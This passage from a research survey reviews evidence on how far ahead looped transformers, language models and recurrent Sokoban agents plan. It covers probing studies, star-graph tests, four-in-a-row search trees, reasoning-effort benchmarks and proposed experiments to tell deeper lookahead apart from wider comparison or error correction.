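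The researchers then tested whether the model uses the states that the probes read. They ran it on a second question about the same circle with a different starting point, copied the activations around the answer position into the run on the first question, and let the remaining loops finish. On six-hop questions, copying the activations after the second loop or later always produced the second question's answer in two of the three runs shown. In the third, this happened only from the sixth loop onwards.

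The answer therefore depends on the copied state, but a state that contained only the new starting point would pass the same test. A stricter version copies the state from a question about a different circle. If that state holds the current point of the walk, the model should continue from there along the arrows of the circle in its own question. This happened above chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19 percent of cases. So it is less certain that the model steps forward from the point the probes can read.

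These results show that training sets the number of hops per loop. Each row of the table is a separately trained network, so the results do not show whether one model looks further ahead when it runs for longer. A model that makes two hops in each of its four loops might reach 16 hops if it ran for eight loops, or it might fail. Sesodia and colleagues did not test this.

### Running more loops than in training

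In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops while keeping the weights fixed. They trained small looped transformers on 2,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation such as "spouse". The prompt gives a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end. The facts are not in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve each one from its weights.

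When the models ran for as many loops as in training, they did poorly on chains longer than those they had trained on. With more loops, the same weights solved longer chains.

| Loops in training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| 2 to 8, chosen at random | 12 hops | 19 hops |

Solved depth grew with computation, at least for following a chain, but extra loops helped only the models trained with more than four loops.

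Shapiro obtained a more regular curve from the model with a 12-layer loop, which applies one step of a rule per loop. Shapiro imposed this rate by grading the state after each loop against the correct intermediate answer. Solved depth therefore rises by one with each loop up to a ceiling, which Shapiro placed where accuracy falls below about 71 percent.

| Longest chain in training | Ceiling | Ratio |
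|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 17.9 | 1.49 |

The ratio is nearly constant only with enough training. The model in the last row solved 10 percent of 18-step chains after 2,000 training steps and 70 percent after 6,000. A low ceiling may therefore be due to too little training rather than the architecture.

### Why longer chains fail

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) compared two designs on chains of facts. One keeps the current entity at a fixed position and moves its attention along the list of relations, one relation per loop. The other, Kohli and colleagues' design, builds each new entity at the position of its relation, so the computation moves along the prompt one or two positions per loop. Both learned from chains of up to 11 hops and could continue the same process beyond that.

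In the fixed-position design, the stored entity deteriorates on long prompts. On chains of 29 hops, the model made the next hop correctly only 5.5 percent of the time between hops 12 and 19. Replacing its stored state with the state from the same loop of a run on only the first 19 hops raised accuracy to 83.6 percent. The damaged state had therefore caused most of the errors, and the rest of the mechanism still worked.

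In the other design, the average peak probability of the correct entity falls along the chain, from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16 on 29-hop chains. An entity also has to be recent to be useful. After a few more loops, a decoder could still identify one early entity in 97 percent of cases, but the model's score for the next hop from it had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04.

Neither design reliably recovers from a mistake. If h_k is the probability that hop k goes wrong when all earlier hops were right, the chance of completing K hops without an error is

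(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_K).

A model with a constant error rate of 2 percent per hop would complete about 82 percent of 10-hop chains and 45 percent of 40-hop chains. Real models can fail much more abruptly. Shapiro's model solved 97.7 percent of 12-step chains but only 11 percent of 22-step chains. At a constant error rate per step, it would have solved about 96 percent of the longer chains. Its error rate must have risen sharply beyond the training range, as we would expect if its internal states deteriorate.

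### When extra loops do harm

Extra loops can also make a model lose an answer it has already reached. Shapiro's model moved past the answer when it ran for more loops than a problem needed. Of the extra states, 93 percent held the correct next item in the chain, and only one state in 384 stayed on the answer.

In the models of Kohli and colleagues, the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer instead rises with each loop, peaks and then declines. The peak is lower for longer chains, so they have less of a lead to lose. The decline was slowest in the model trained with random loop counts, but even this model did no better on longer chains with more than 15 loops.

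Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, found a similar benefit from random loop counts in binary addition. Models trained with a fixed rule for the number of loops were often accurate only within a narrow range of loop counts. Runs that did equally well on sums of fewer than 20 digits also differed widely on longer ones. Randomly varying the number of training loops by up to five reduced both problems. The study's main score uses the correct answer to pick the best loop count for each sum, so it measures whether the model had a correct answer at some point, but not whether it would have stopped there.

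A model may also stay accurate over extra loops because those loops do very little. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small language models in which learned weights control how strongly each repeated pass changes the hidden state. When training sometimes ran the block only once, the first pass made most of the change and later passes made small corrections. When training always ran the block two to four times, later passes kept most of their strength, and running eight passes raised the prediction loss only slightly. Neither addition nor prediction loss measures lookahead, but these results mean that stable accuracy over many loops is not evidence that each loop adds another step.

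### Reach that triples with each loop

Following a chain one hop at a time gives linear growth: four loops reach 4 hops. A different method can give exponential growth. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a simplified looped transformer that decides which points of a network are connected. Its state is a table with a row and a column for every point. At the start, the table P records only direct links. Each loop multiplies three copies of the current table together, so P becomes P³, then P⁹, and after t loops

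P^(3^t).

The table P^m covers routes of up to m steps, so reach triples with every loop.

| Loops | Reach at one hop per loop | Reach if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 81 |
| 6 | 6 | 729 |

Lookahead can triple with each loop because the model updates every point at once. After two loops, it has information about routes of up to nine steps from every point, and the third loop joins three of these end to end. A model that tracks only its current position has no stored routes to join. Updating every point takes more memory, since the model keeps a table with an entry for every pair of points.

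The useful distance after t loops is much shorter than 3^t, because multiplying the tables spreads a signal in all directions and may leave it too weak at a distant point to count as a connection. By the paper's formula, about 16 steps guarantee a correct answer on a line of four points, while a line of 16 points takes about 400. The guarantee for 16 points therefore requires six loops, which give 729 steps, since five give only 243. In the experiment, a model trained with three loops on lines of four points correctly recovered lines of 16 points with six loops.

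With too many loops, the same model reports connections that don't exist. Three loops don't fully solve even the training problems, so a small error remains when training ends. The model compensates by shifting its output slightly towards treating all points as connected, and further loops compound this shift. Only a limited range of loop counts is therefore useful, since the model misses real connections when it runs too few. Training with more loops widens this range but can make the model harder to train.

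Yang and colleagues left out several parts of an ordinary transformer, including the attention softmax and the feed-forward layers, so it is unclear how often full models learn this method. Sesodia and colleagues' models could in principle have used a similar one, working out where two hops lead from every point and then combining the results, but the staircase suggests that they moved one point at a time. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* offers a way to tell such methods apart by measuring how the number of loops a model needs grows with the length of the problem. Linear growth points to step-by-step work, while logarithmic growth points to a method that multiplies its reach with each loop.

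### Evidence from large looped language models

The clearest results come from small models trained on a single task, and the evidence from large looped language models is much weaker. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn-3.5B, which loops a block of four layers. They gave it short arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to write only the answer. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent in its internal state before the answer, 7.

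The researchers found little sign of this. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer rose together over the first few loops, with the final answer ranked higher. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook the final answer at around the sixth loop, and the researchers did not explain why.

Extra loops also barely improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1 percent of them with four loops and 4.9 percent with 32, and did no better with up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved at least 24.9 percent.

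Lu and colleagues did not rule out hidden steps. They may have missed some because they converted internal states into words using the model's own output layers, without training any probes. Sesodia and colleagues point out that in their small models, this kind of readout showed the successive hops in only one run per loop budget, while probes found them in most runs. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, which may make it harder to learn a fixed number of steps per loop.

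Probes can also miss information that a model contains. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether probes could find a digit that a model had merely copied from the question. In Ouro-1.4B, another looped language model, an ordinary probe identified the digit at the last position of the prompt in only 15 to 23 percent of cases. A probe that compared prompts differing only in that digit succeeded in 92 to 97 percent. The failure of an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has not computed something.

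Ouro gains more from its loops than Huginn does. Its GSM8K accuracy without written reasoning rises from 6.5 percent after one loop to 23 percent after four. But nearly all the gain comes from the second loop, which also improves Ouro's scores on tests with no arithmetic. If each loop resolved one more step, we would expect the third and fourth loops to help with longer problems.

Shalev Merin also found a faint trace of an unwritten intermediate sum in Ouro. Editing it changed the answer in 4 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for a random edit. The paper leaves open whether the model uses this value at that position. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) describes the same work as showing that Ouro does not use it, a stronger claim than the paper's November 2026 version supports. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* studies how Ouro's later loops redirect the retrieval of facts in two-hop questions.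 That would be step-by-step work across loops, but over only two steps.

### Chains and choices

The experiments on arrows and stored facts don't test lookahead for a choice, and neither does Shapiro's, because the model never has to compare two routes. Yang and colleagues' task includes branching networks, but the model only has to report which points are connected, not choose a path.

Mazes come closer, because a solver has to work out which branch at a junction leads to the goal. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) tested a recurrent maze network, convolutional like the Sokoban agents, that had trained for 30 iterations on mazes of 9 by 9 squares. It solved all 32 new mazes of that size by iteration 25 and still solved them all at iteration 120. Its output for each square settled after an average of 6.2 iterations on these mazes and 19.7 on mazes of 33 by 33,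 roughly as expected if a solution spreads through the maze at a steady speed. However, the output can settle on a wrong answer, and the result comes from a single trained network.

Models that feed a hidden state back in as the next input, instead of looping their layers, also show some evidence of search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) used interventions to find that the intermediate states of one such model carry the variables of a forward search. It also found that this kind of recurrence helped models solve problems deeper than those in training.

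The Looped Actor is the main example of a looped transformer that has to choose, and its extra loops mostly improved the prediction of nearby pushes. The largest gains from looping therefore come from tasks without a choice. The star graphs of Xu and colleagues could help fill this gap in the evidence, since the model has to pick a branch and the required lookahead is known. Researchers would need to train one looped model on short branches, then test it on longer ones at several forced loop counts.

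## Lookahead in language models with and without written reasoning

A language model produces each token in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. The computation in that pass affects how far ahead the model can look, and so does the number of reasoning tokens it writes before it answers.

In a single pass, the best models tested can follow a chain of five to eight steps. With written reasoning, models can follow much longer chains. But when researchers compared models' written lines of play in a board game with the moves they chose, the choices depended almost entirely on the position right after the first move. There is little direct evidence on whether a longer chain of thought makes the same model look further ahead.

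### Star graphs in a single pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues tested how many steps a model can work out without writing any of them down. The model is given a star graph, with k branches of m points each, as a shuffled list of connected pairs. It must name the first point on the branch that leads to the target. It can trace back from the target or follow all the branches forwards at once, but either way it needs m steps in sequence.

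A model that guesses among the branches is right 1/k of the time, so the researchers rescaled accuracy:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect score. The researchers tested each length with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model has latent planning capacity at a given length if, for at least one of these branch counts, guessing would match its score in fewer than one in 100,000 tests. The table shows the greatest length at which each model met this criterion.

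| Model | Preparation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
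| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches much better, but they handled paths only a few steps longer. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches and only three steps, which every fine-tuned language model solved.

These figures depend on the number of test questions. The GPT models answered 100 questions for each type of graph and the Qwen models 2,048, so a GPT model had to score further above the guessing rate to pass. Without examples, GPT-5.4 got 25 of 100 six-step questions right with ten branches, one short of the 26 it needed. It also scored above the guessing rate with every other number of branches, so its capacity without examples is probably at least six steps.

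### What sets the ceiling

Versions of the small transformer with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps, so the number of layers doesn't seem to cause the three-step limit. Xu and colleagues attribute the limit to training. They trained each model on graphs of a single length and graded only its final answer. The models first learned to name any point next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. Some then jumped to near-perfect accuracy, while others never improved. A model gets no credit for working out only part of the path, so it has little to guide it towards the full method.

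Earlier work they cite supports this explanation. Small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems could look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. They could learn the method on short problems and then extend it.

Models also did better on longer graphs at test time than when they trained on those graphs directly. Training on six-step graphs left both GPT-4o and Qwen 3-32B guessing. After training on five-step graphs, however, the best models stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps. (The paper's abstract gives eight as the maximum, but one passage implies nine for GPT-4o.)

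When the fine-tuned models failed on longer graphs, they often named a point further along the correct branch. Such answers made up 95 percent of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. It had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped before reaching the centre. The skill score counts these answers as failures, although the model had identified the right branch.

### Writing out the steps

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the path from the target back to the centre, one point at a time. After only about 20 training updates, all four Qwen models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly. At each step, the model only has to find the point connected to the one it has just written, rather than trace the whole path in one pass, because the text records the points it has already found.

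The increase from five steps to 20 can't be attributed to extra computation alone, because the training also changed. The models that reached 20 steps were trained on every intermediate point, while the others were trained only on final answers. The weights also differ, so the two results don't belong on one depth curve.

Another experiment in the paper shows that training on written steps can account for part of the gain, but only on the simplest graphs. The researchers further trained the small transformer that wrote out the path, gradually removing the written points until it gave only the answer. It could then solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass, whereas the version trained only on answers had failed at four steps. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps.

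In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to feed their hidden states back several times before writing a token, and to predict the next few tokens from those states. Their model solved 35.5 percent of 9 by 9 Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5 percent for both an ordinary model and one given blank extra tokens to compute with. Blank tokens add computation but no serial layers, so the gain could come from the longer serial chain, the training to predict ahead, or both.

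Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on star graphs only with reasoning off. To isolate the effect of computation, researchers could give it the same graphs with reasoning off and at each effort setting. It would probably solve much longer graphs with reasoning on, because the written method is easy to learn, but the test would only measure how well it follows a chain with one possible continuation at each step.

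### How far ahead a chain of thought is predictable

A model that reasons in text may also plan parts of that text before writing them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the test tasks. The 12 tasks ranged from counting digits to competition mathematics. They trained probes on the hidden state at each point in the reasoning to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

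Even in the specially trained model, the probes could predict only a short way ahead. Their top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. On more regular tasks, such as counting, the probes could predict further.

The clearest result comes from a task in which the model counts how often a digit appears and says whether the total is even or odd. Right after the model counted the last digit, the probe could identify the answer with 97 percent probability in the specially trained model and 94 percent in Qwen3-32B. One digit earlier, the probability was 51 percent in both, about chance. The models therefore don't seem to work out the answer in advance and then write a count to match.

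On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning. But these early predictions were generally less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as reflecting a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan.

This doesn't contradict the five to eight steps of lookahead in star graphs. A model that has to answer at once must do all its lookahead in one pass, but a model that can write out a count doesn't need to compute the total early. The probes show how much a model has computed at each point, which may be less than it could compute if the task required it. Probing for future wording is also a strict test of planning, because a model may have selected its next step but not the words for it.

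### Predicting the length of the reasoning

Studies disagree about whether a model's hidden state predicts how long it will reason. Xu, Yu and colleagues found that these predictions were mostly weak. The main exceptions were tasks where longer inputs need longer reasoning, so a probe could estimate the length of the reasoning from the length of the input.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger predictions on mathematics problems. In one model, a linear probe on the question alone predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation of 0.84. The problems came from five difficulty levels, and harder problems usually take more tokens, so the probe may have detected the problem's difficulty.

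The researchers then took the average difference in activations between hard and easy problems and changed the reasoning length by adding this difference to the model's activations or subtracting it. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests from 66.9 to 68.8 percent. This method changes the budget without changing the weights, so it is useful for drawing depth curves. But a model can represent that a problem will take a long time without having computed any of the steps, so predictable length is not evidence of lookahead.

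There is also some evidence that a model's activations predict its later tokens better as it writes more. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, two small models wrote 60 guesses of people's heights. As the sequence got longer, their activations predicted numbers eight tokens ahead more accurately. By the end, the activations explained nearly 80 percent of the variation between sequences in one model and almost all of it in the other. The researchers suggest that the models settle on a plan as their own text accumulates. But the models always wrote their most likely next token. This tends to produce repetitive text, which would also make later numbers easier to predict.

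### Search trees in four-in-a-row

Chen and colleagues compared models' written lines of play with their moves in four-in-a-row, on a board of four rows and nine columns where players can place a piece on any empty square. They ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models, counting different effort settings as separate models. They had complete reasoning for 14 of these models, which gave 9,696 traces.

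To check the search trees that GPT-5 extracted, a person made trees by hand for 140 of the traces. The handmade and extracted trees agreed on the length of the longest line in 98.6 percent of these traces and were identical in 75 percent. Most disagreements involved a single move. Errors in reading the traces are therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

The longest line averaged 1.78 plies across the models, from 1.00 in the shallowest to 3.48 in the deepest. An average near two means that a model typically considered its own move and one reply. An earlier study estimated that human players look four to six plies ahead, but it inferred this by fitting a model to their moves. The comparison is only rough, because people may consider lines that they would not write down, and language models may write down lines that they do not consider.

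Models that wrote larger trees won more games. Chen and colleagues then predicted win rate from depth and breadth together, where breadth is the number of first moves considered. Breadth was a significant predictor, but adding depth did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 models and those that searched deeper also tended to search more broadly.

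### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

Chen and colleagues next asked whether the models used the later moves they had written. They fitted simple formulas that predict a model's choice from its tree. Each formula starts with a score h(s) for a position s, based on how central each side's pieces are and how many unfinished rows it has. The value of a position with further moves below it is

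V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (value of the best continuation for the player to move).

The weight γ sets how much later moves count. At γ = 0, only the position right after the first move matters, which the researchers call a myopic choice. At γ = 1, the value comes entirely from the ends of the written lines.

For example, suppose move A scores 5 at first but −3 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 2 and then 1. Move A is worth 5 − 8γ and move B is worth 2 − γ, so the formula ranks A higher when γ is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and B higher when γ is above that.

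The myopic formula predicted choices better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. When the formulas predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. When the researchers let γ vary, its best-fitting value was close to zero for every model.

The scoring function may have made the choices look more myopic than they were. An opponent's three-in-a-row is already visible on the board, so a score that counts it already reflects the threat of a win on the next move. A model that worked out the winning reply and blocked it could therefore look myopic. The full-tree formula may also fit badly because its scores for later positions are wrong, even if the model considers those positions. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by repeating the analysis with more general features, with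 weights fitted to each model's choices. The myopic formula still fitted better for every model.

They also tested the written text more directly by deleting paragraphs from the reasoning of three models. After each deletion, they closed the reasoning and had the model choose a move based on the remaining text. They removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision from every version.

| Text removed besides the final decision | How often the move changed |
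|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0–2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Everything about the most-analysed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| Only the deeper paragraphs about the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

Removing all the reasoning about the chosen move often changed the model's choice, so the reasoning clearly affects the decision. But putting back the paragraphs that discussed only the first move was almost enough to restore the original choice. Also putting back the paragraphs that looked further ahead lowered the rate of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points.

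This test could still miss ways the deeper lines affect the model's choice. A model may work through several replies and then write that a move is safe. If the researchers delete the replies but keep that verdict, the model can make the same choice without them. The experiment shows that the model rarely needs the deeper text when it picks a move, but that text may still have affected what the model wrote before picking. To test that, researchers could delete a deeper line as soon as the model has written it, then let the model continue reasoning.

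### GPT-OSS-120B at two effort levels

Most of these results compare different models, so they can't show what more thinking does for any one of them. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B, which Chen and colleagues ran at medium and high effort with the same weights. At high effort, it wrote larger trees and won more games.

The results do not show how much of the increase in tree size came from longer lines and how much from considering more first moves. A tree of 12 moves could be 12 candidates with no replies, six candidates with one reply each, or a single line of 12 plies. The higher win rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a player can also improve by checking more candidates. Extra reasoning helped this model, but the results don't show that the model looked further ahead.

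The fitted weights give a hint about whether GPT-OSS-120B relied more on its later moves at higher effort. With the general set of features, the best weight γ was 0.44 at medium effort and 0.21 at high effort, two of only three values above zero in the 13 fits. We would expect γ to rise if extra effort made the model rely more on deeper lines, but it fell. The fall may not mean much, because it comes from a single pair of estimates without error ranges, and both weights were close to zero with the original features.

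Comparisons between models can also give the opposite answer to comparisons within a model. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models as agents that operate a computer. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tasks, with a correlation of about −0.70. Yet raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved five models, left four unchanged and harmed one, so the correlation across models doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that depth didn't help to predict win rates across models once breadth was included, but that doesn't show whether deeper search would help a particular model.

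### Why the two sets of results can both be true

The star graphs and four-in-a-row measure different things, so a model that can follow seven steps without writing may still ignore the second ply of a line it has written. In a star graph, the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guess at the first choice. In four-in-a-row, a player can often find a good move by counting threats on the board. A model may therefore do well without looking far ahead, and its choices are then weak evidence of how far it could look.

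The steps also differ in difficulty. To use a long line of moves in the board game, a model must compare the opponent's possible replies and carry the result back to the first move, which is much harder than storing a place in a chain.

Training may also matter. The models that wrote out 20-step paths had learned a procedure in which each written point was needed for the next, while the game-playing models had no special training in how to use the lines they wrote. Written text can support long lookahead, but a model may write long lines without making much use of them.

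### Newer models at different effort levels

Several later studies vary reasoning effort in newer models, and most find that more effort raises success. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, higher effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 1.25 to 4.90 tasks solved out of five in the harder condition. The extra reasoning reduced failed searches. The study found no evidence that the agent was finding the more efficient sequence of actions, so an agent can solve more tasks without planning a better route.

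More reasoning effort can also hurt performance in ways that hide any gain in lookahead. In *LOLPlay* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks in a real-time video game at both low and medium effort, and six at high effort. The game continues while the model reasons, so a better plan may arrive too late. The study could not separate the effect of delay from the effect of reasoning. Turn-based problems are better suited to measuring lookahead because the position doesn't change while the model reasons.

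Go problems meet that condition and have known solutions. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) used positions where only one move, or one of a few, saves or captures a group of stones. They turned the models' written reasoning into search trees, as Chen and colleagues did. The table shows results for Kimi-K2.5, the strongest open model they tested, when it had to find the move without a list of options.

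| Difficulty | Correct first move | Longest written line, in moves | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 27.8% | 4.8 | 31,100 |
| Medium | 11.0% | 5.3 | 28,700 |
| Hard | 4.4% | 4.9 | 31,800 |

Harder problems generally have longer solutions, but the model's lines stayed at about five moves and its accuracy fell sharply. It also used about the same number of tokens at each level, so it did not reason for longer on harder problems. Its lines were still much longer than the 1.78 plies in four-in-a-row, which suggests that the short lines there were partly due to the game. Bai and colleagues did not vary the reasoning effort, so we don't know whether more effort would have lengthened the lines.

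*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of effort and lookahead in recent models. It uses Petri nets, diagrams in which places hold counters and each step removes counters from some places and adds them to others. Some questions ask for the smallest number of steps needed to put enough counters in a given place. Others ask how many different states the system can reach within a set number of steps, or about its long-run behaviour. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

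| Model | Medium effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol improved substantially with both increases in effort, while Claude Opus 5 stopped improving after high effort. The same effort label can correspond to very different numbers of tokens in different model families, so these results don't show which model uses a given number of tokens better.

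These scores combine all the question types, only some of which require looking ahead to a particular goal. Koussios and colleagues also compared the length of individual answers after removing differences between models and between questions. Longer reasoning was then clearly associated with correct answers only on questions that asked for the smallest number of steps. It made little difference when the model had to count reachable states, which requires a broad search instead of a long one. We would expect this pattern if extra reasoning helps models follow longer lines, but it is only a correlation. A model might also write more when it is making good progress and stop early when it isn't.

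The benchmark's data could support a more direct test of whether extra effort extends lookahead. For the smallest-number-of-steps questions, the correct answer is the length of the shortest solution. Koussios and colleagues have released the questions and the models' outputs, so researchers could group these questions by answer and compare accuracy at each effort level. If extra effort extends lookahead, accuracy should start to collapse at a higher number of steps with each increase in effort. If it only makes models more careful, accuracy should improve on both short and long solutions, but the collapse should start at about the same number of steps. Researchers would first have to set aside questions where the same few steps repeat, since a model can answer those by multiplication without following every step.

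## Checking that extra computation bought deeper lookahead

An agent that solves more levels after more thinking may not be looking further ahead. It may instead have compared more options, corrected a mistake in its plan, or needed a few steps for its hidden state to settle.

*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) is an early account of the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues later probed. It breaks down the effect of six thinking steps and shows that the agent's net improvement on medium levels combines gains and losses.

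| Result on medium levels | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher reward with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower reward with thinking | 5.26% |
| Failed both ways | 16.50% |

With thinking steps, the agent solved about 29 percent of the levels it failed without them, and failed about 3 percent of the levels it solved without them. A higher reward is weaker evidence of deeper lookahead than a newly solved level. For example, in one level the agent walked back and forth before its first push when it had no thinking steps. With thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and then played the same solution.

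### Four explanations and their predictions

The explanations differ on which features of a level should increase the thinking time it needs. Let K₅₀ be the number of thinking steps an agent needs to solve half the levels in a set. The table shows how K₅₀ should change when researchers alter one feature of the levels and keep the others fixed.

| Explanation | Longer required lookahead | More options to compare | More tempting mistakes | Hidden state already settled |
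|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper lookahead | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| Wider comparison | Same | Rises | Same | Same |
| Error correction | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| Settling | Same | Same | Same | Falls to near zero |

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent, so several columns may show an effect.

To test for wider comparison, researchers can add alternatives without making any of them longer. This is easy in star graphs, where the number of branches and their length can be set separately. Separating the two matters because a language model's win rate at four-in-a-row could be predicted from the number of first moves it considered, and the depth of its lines added little to the prediction. In a DRC agent, extra options may take hardly any extra time. Bush and colleagues saw their agent extend several routes within a single tick, whereas a standard search program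 extends one position at a time.

Error correction can improve a plan without extending it. In one of their examples, the agent spent three ticks planning to push two boxes to the same target, although one box could reach only that target. Over the next two ticks, it redirected the other box to a different target. More time does not always fix this kind of mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where their agent kept trying to put two boxes on one target indefinitely.

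A test for error correction needs pairs of levels that require the same lookahead, where only one level in each pair has a tempting wrong route. Error correction and deeper lookahead can overlap, because an agent may need to look far ahead to discover its mistake. In that case, the time it takes to correct the mistake should increase with the distance to whatever reveals it.

Settling is plausible because the hidden state is empty at the start of a level, and the network trained mostly on later states. Researchers could test it by running the agent on an unrelated board for several steps and then switching to the real one. If settling is the whole explanation, this should help as much as spending those steps on the real board. An unrelated board could leave a misleading plan in the hidden state, so they should try several different boards.

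Similarly, Bush and colleagues changed the walls during an episode. After they blocked a planned route, the agent took several more steps to form a new one, even though its hidden state was no longer empty. This suggests the agent needs time to plan, not just time for its hidden state to settle. However, they often changed the board after just one step, which may be too soon for the state to have settled fully. When they opened a shorter route instead, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples they show. They suspect it treats some routes as finished and stops looking for alternatives.

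### Corridors of different lengths

The corridor levels provide the best evidence for deeper lookahead. The tempting push and the choice at the entrance stay the same, but K₅₀ rises from zero thinking steps at corridor length 2 to three at length 14. If the extra steps only allowed settling or a wider comparison of the options at the entrance, K₅₀ would be the same at every length.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Each set of 80 levels consists of reflected and rotated copies of only eight designs, so it contains much less variety than 80 separate designs would. The playable area is also only eight squares wide, so corridors of length 10 and 14 have to bend. The agent may need more time partly because it traces bends more slowly than straight lines. Comparing levels with equally long corridors but different numbers of bends would show how much this matters.

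### Levels with longer solutions

On ordinary levels, researchers usually don't know the required lookahead, so Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the shortest solution. They grouped 50,000 medium levels by the fewest thinking steps the agent needed to solve them. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

This supports the claim that extra time helps with longer problems. But a long solution doesn't always require long lookahead. An agent may be able to place four boxes one after another, in any order, without needing to look beyond the current box.

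The grouping also compares different levels at each budget, so the same pattern can appear even if lookahead doesn't grow. Suppose 100 levels have 20-step solutions and 100 have 40-step solutions. At each budget, the agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each remaining short level and a 10 percent chance of solving each remaining long one.

| Budget | Short levels first solved | Long levels first solved | Average solution length |
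|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 10 | 23.3 steps |
| Medium | 25 | 9 | 25.3 steps |
| Large | 12.5 | 8.1 | 27.9 steps |

The average rises because the agent has already solved most of the short levels, although its ability never changes.

Results from the smaller DRC(1,1) make it less likely that selection alone caused the pattern in DRC(3,3), since we would expect selection to cause the same pattern in both agents. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) also solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the levels it first solved at larger budgets did not have longer solutions. A stronger test would keep the levels fixed and plot the success rate against thinking time separately for short, medium and long solutions.

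### Early pushes

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also looked at when the agent put each box on a target. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it placed its first three boxes later when it had those steps. Across all levels, thinking steps made the agent place its boxes sooner, so the delay on the newly solved levels isn't a general slowdown.

This is good evidence that extra time prevents some greedy pushes. In one level, the agent without extra thinking time first pushed a box one square to the right, which left another box unable to reach its target. With time to think, it started with a different box and solved the level.

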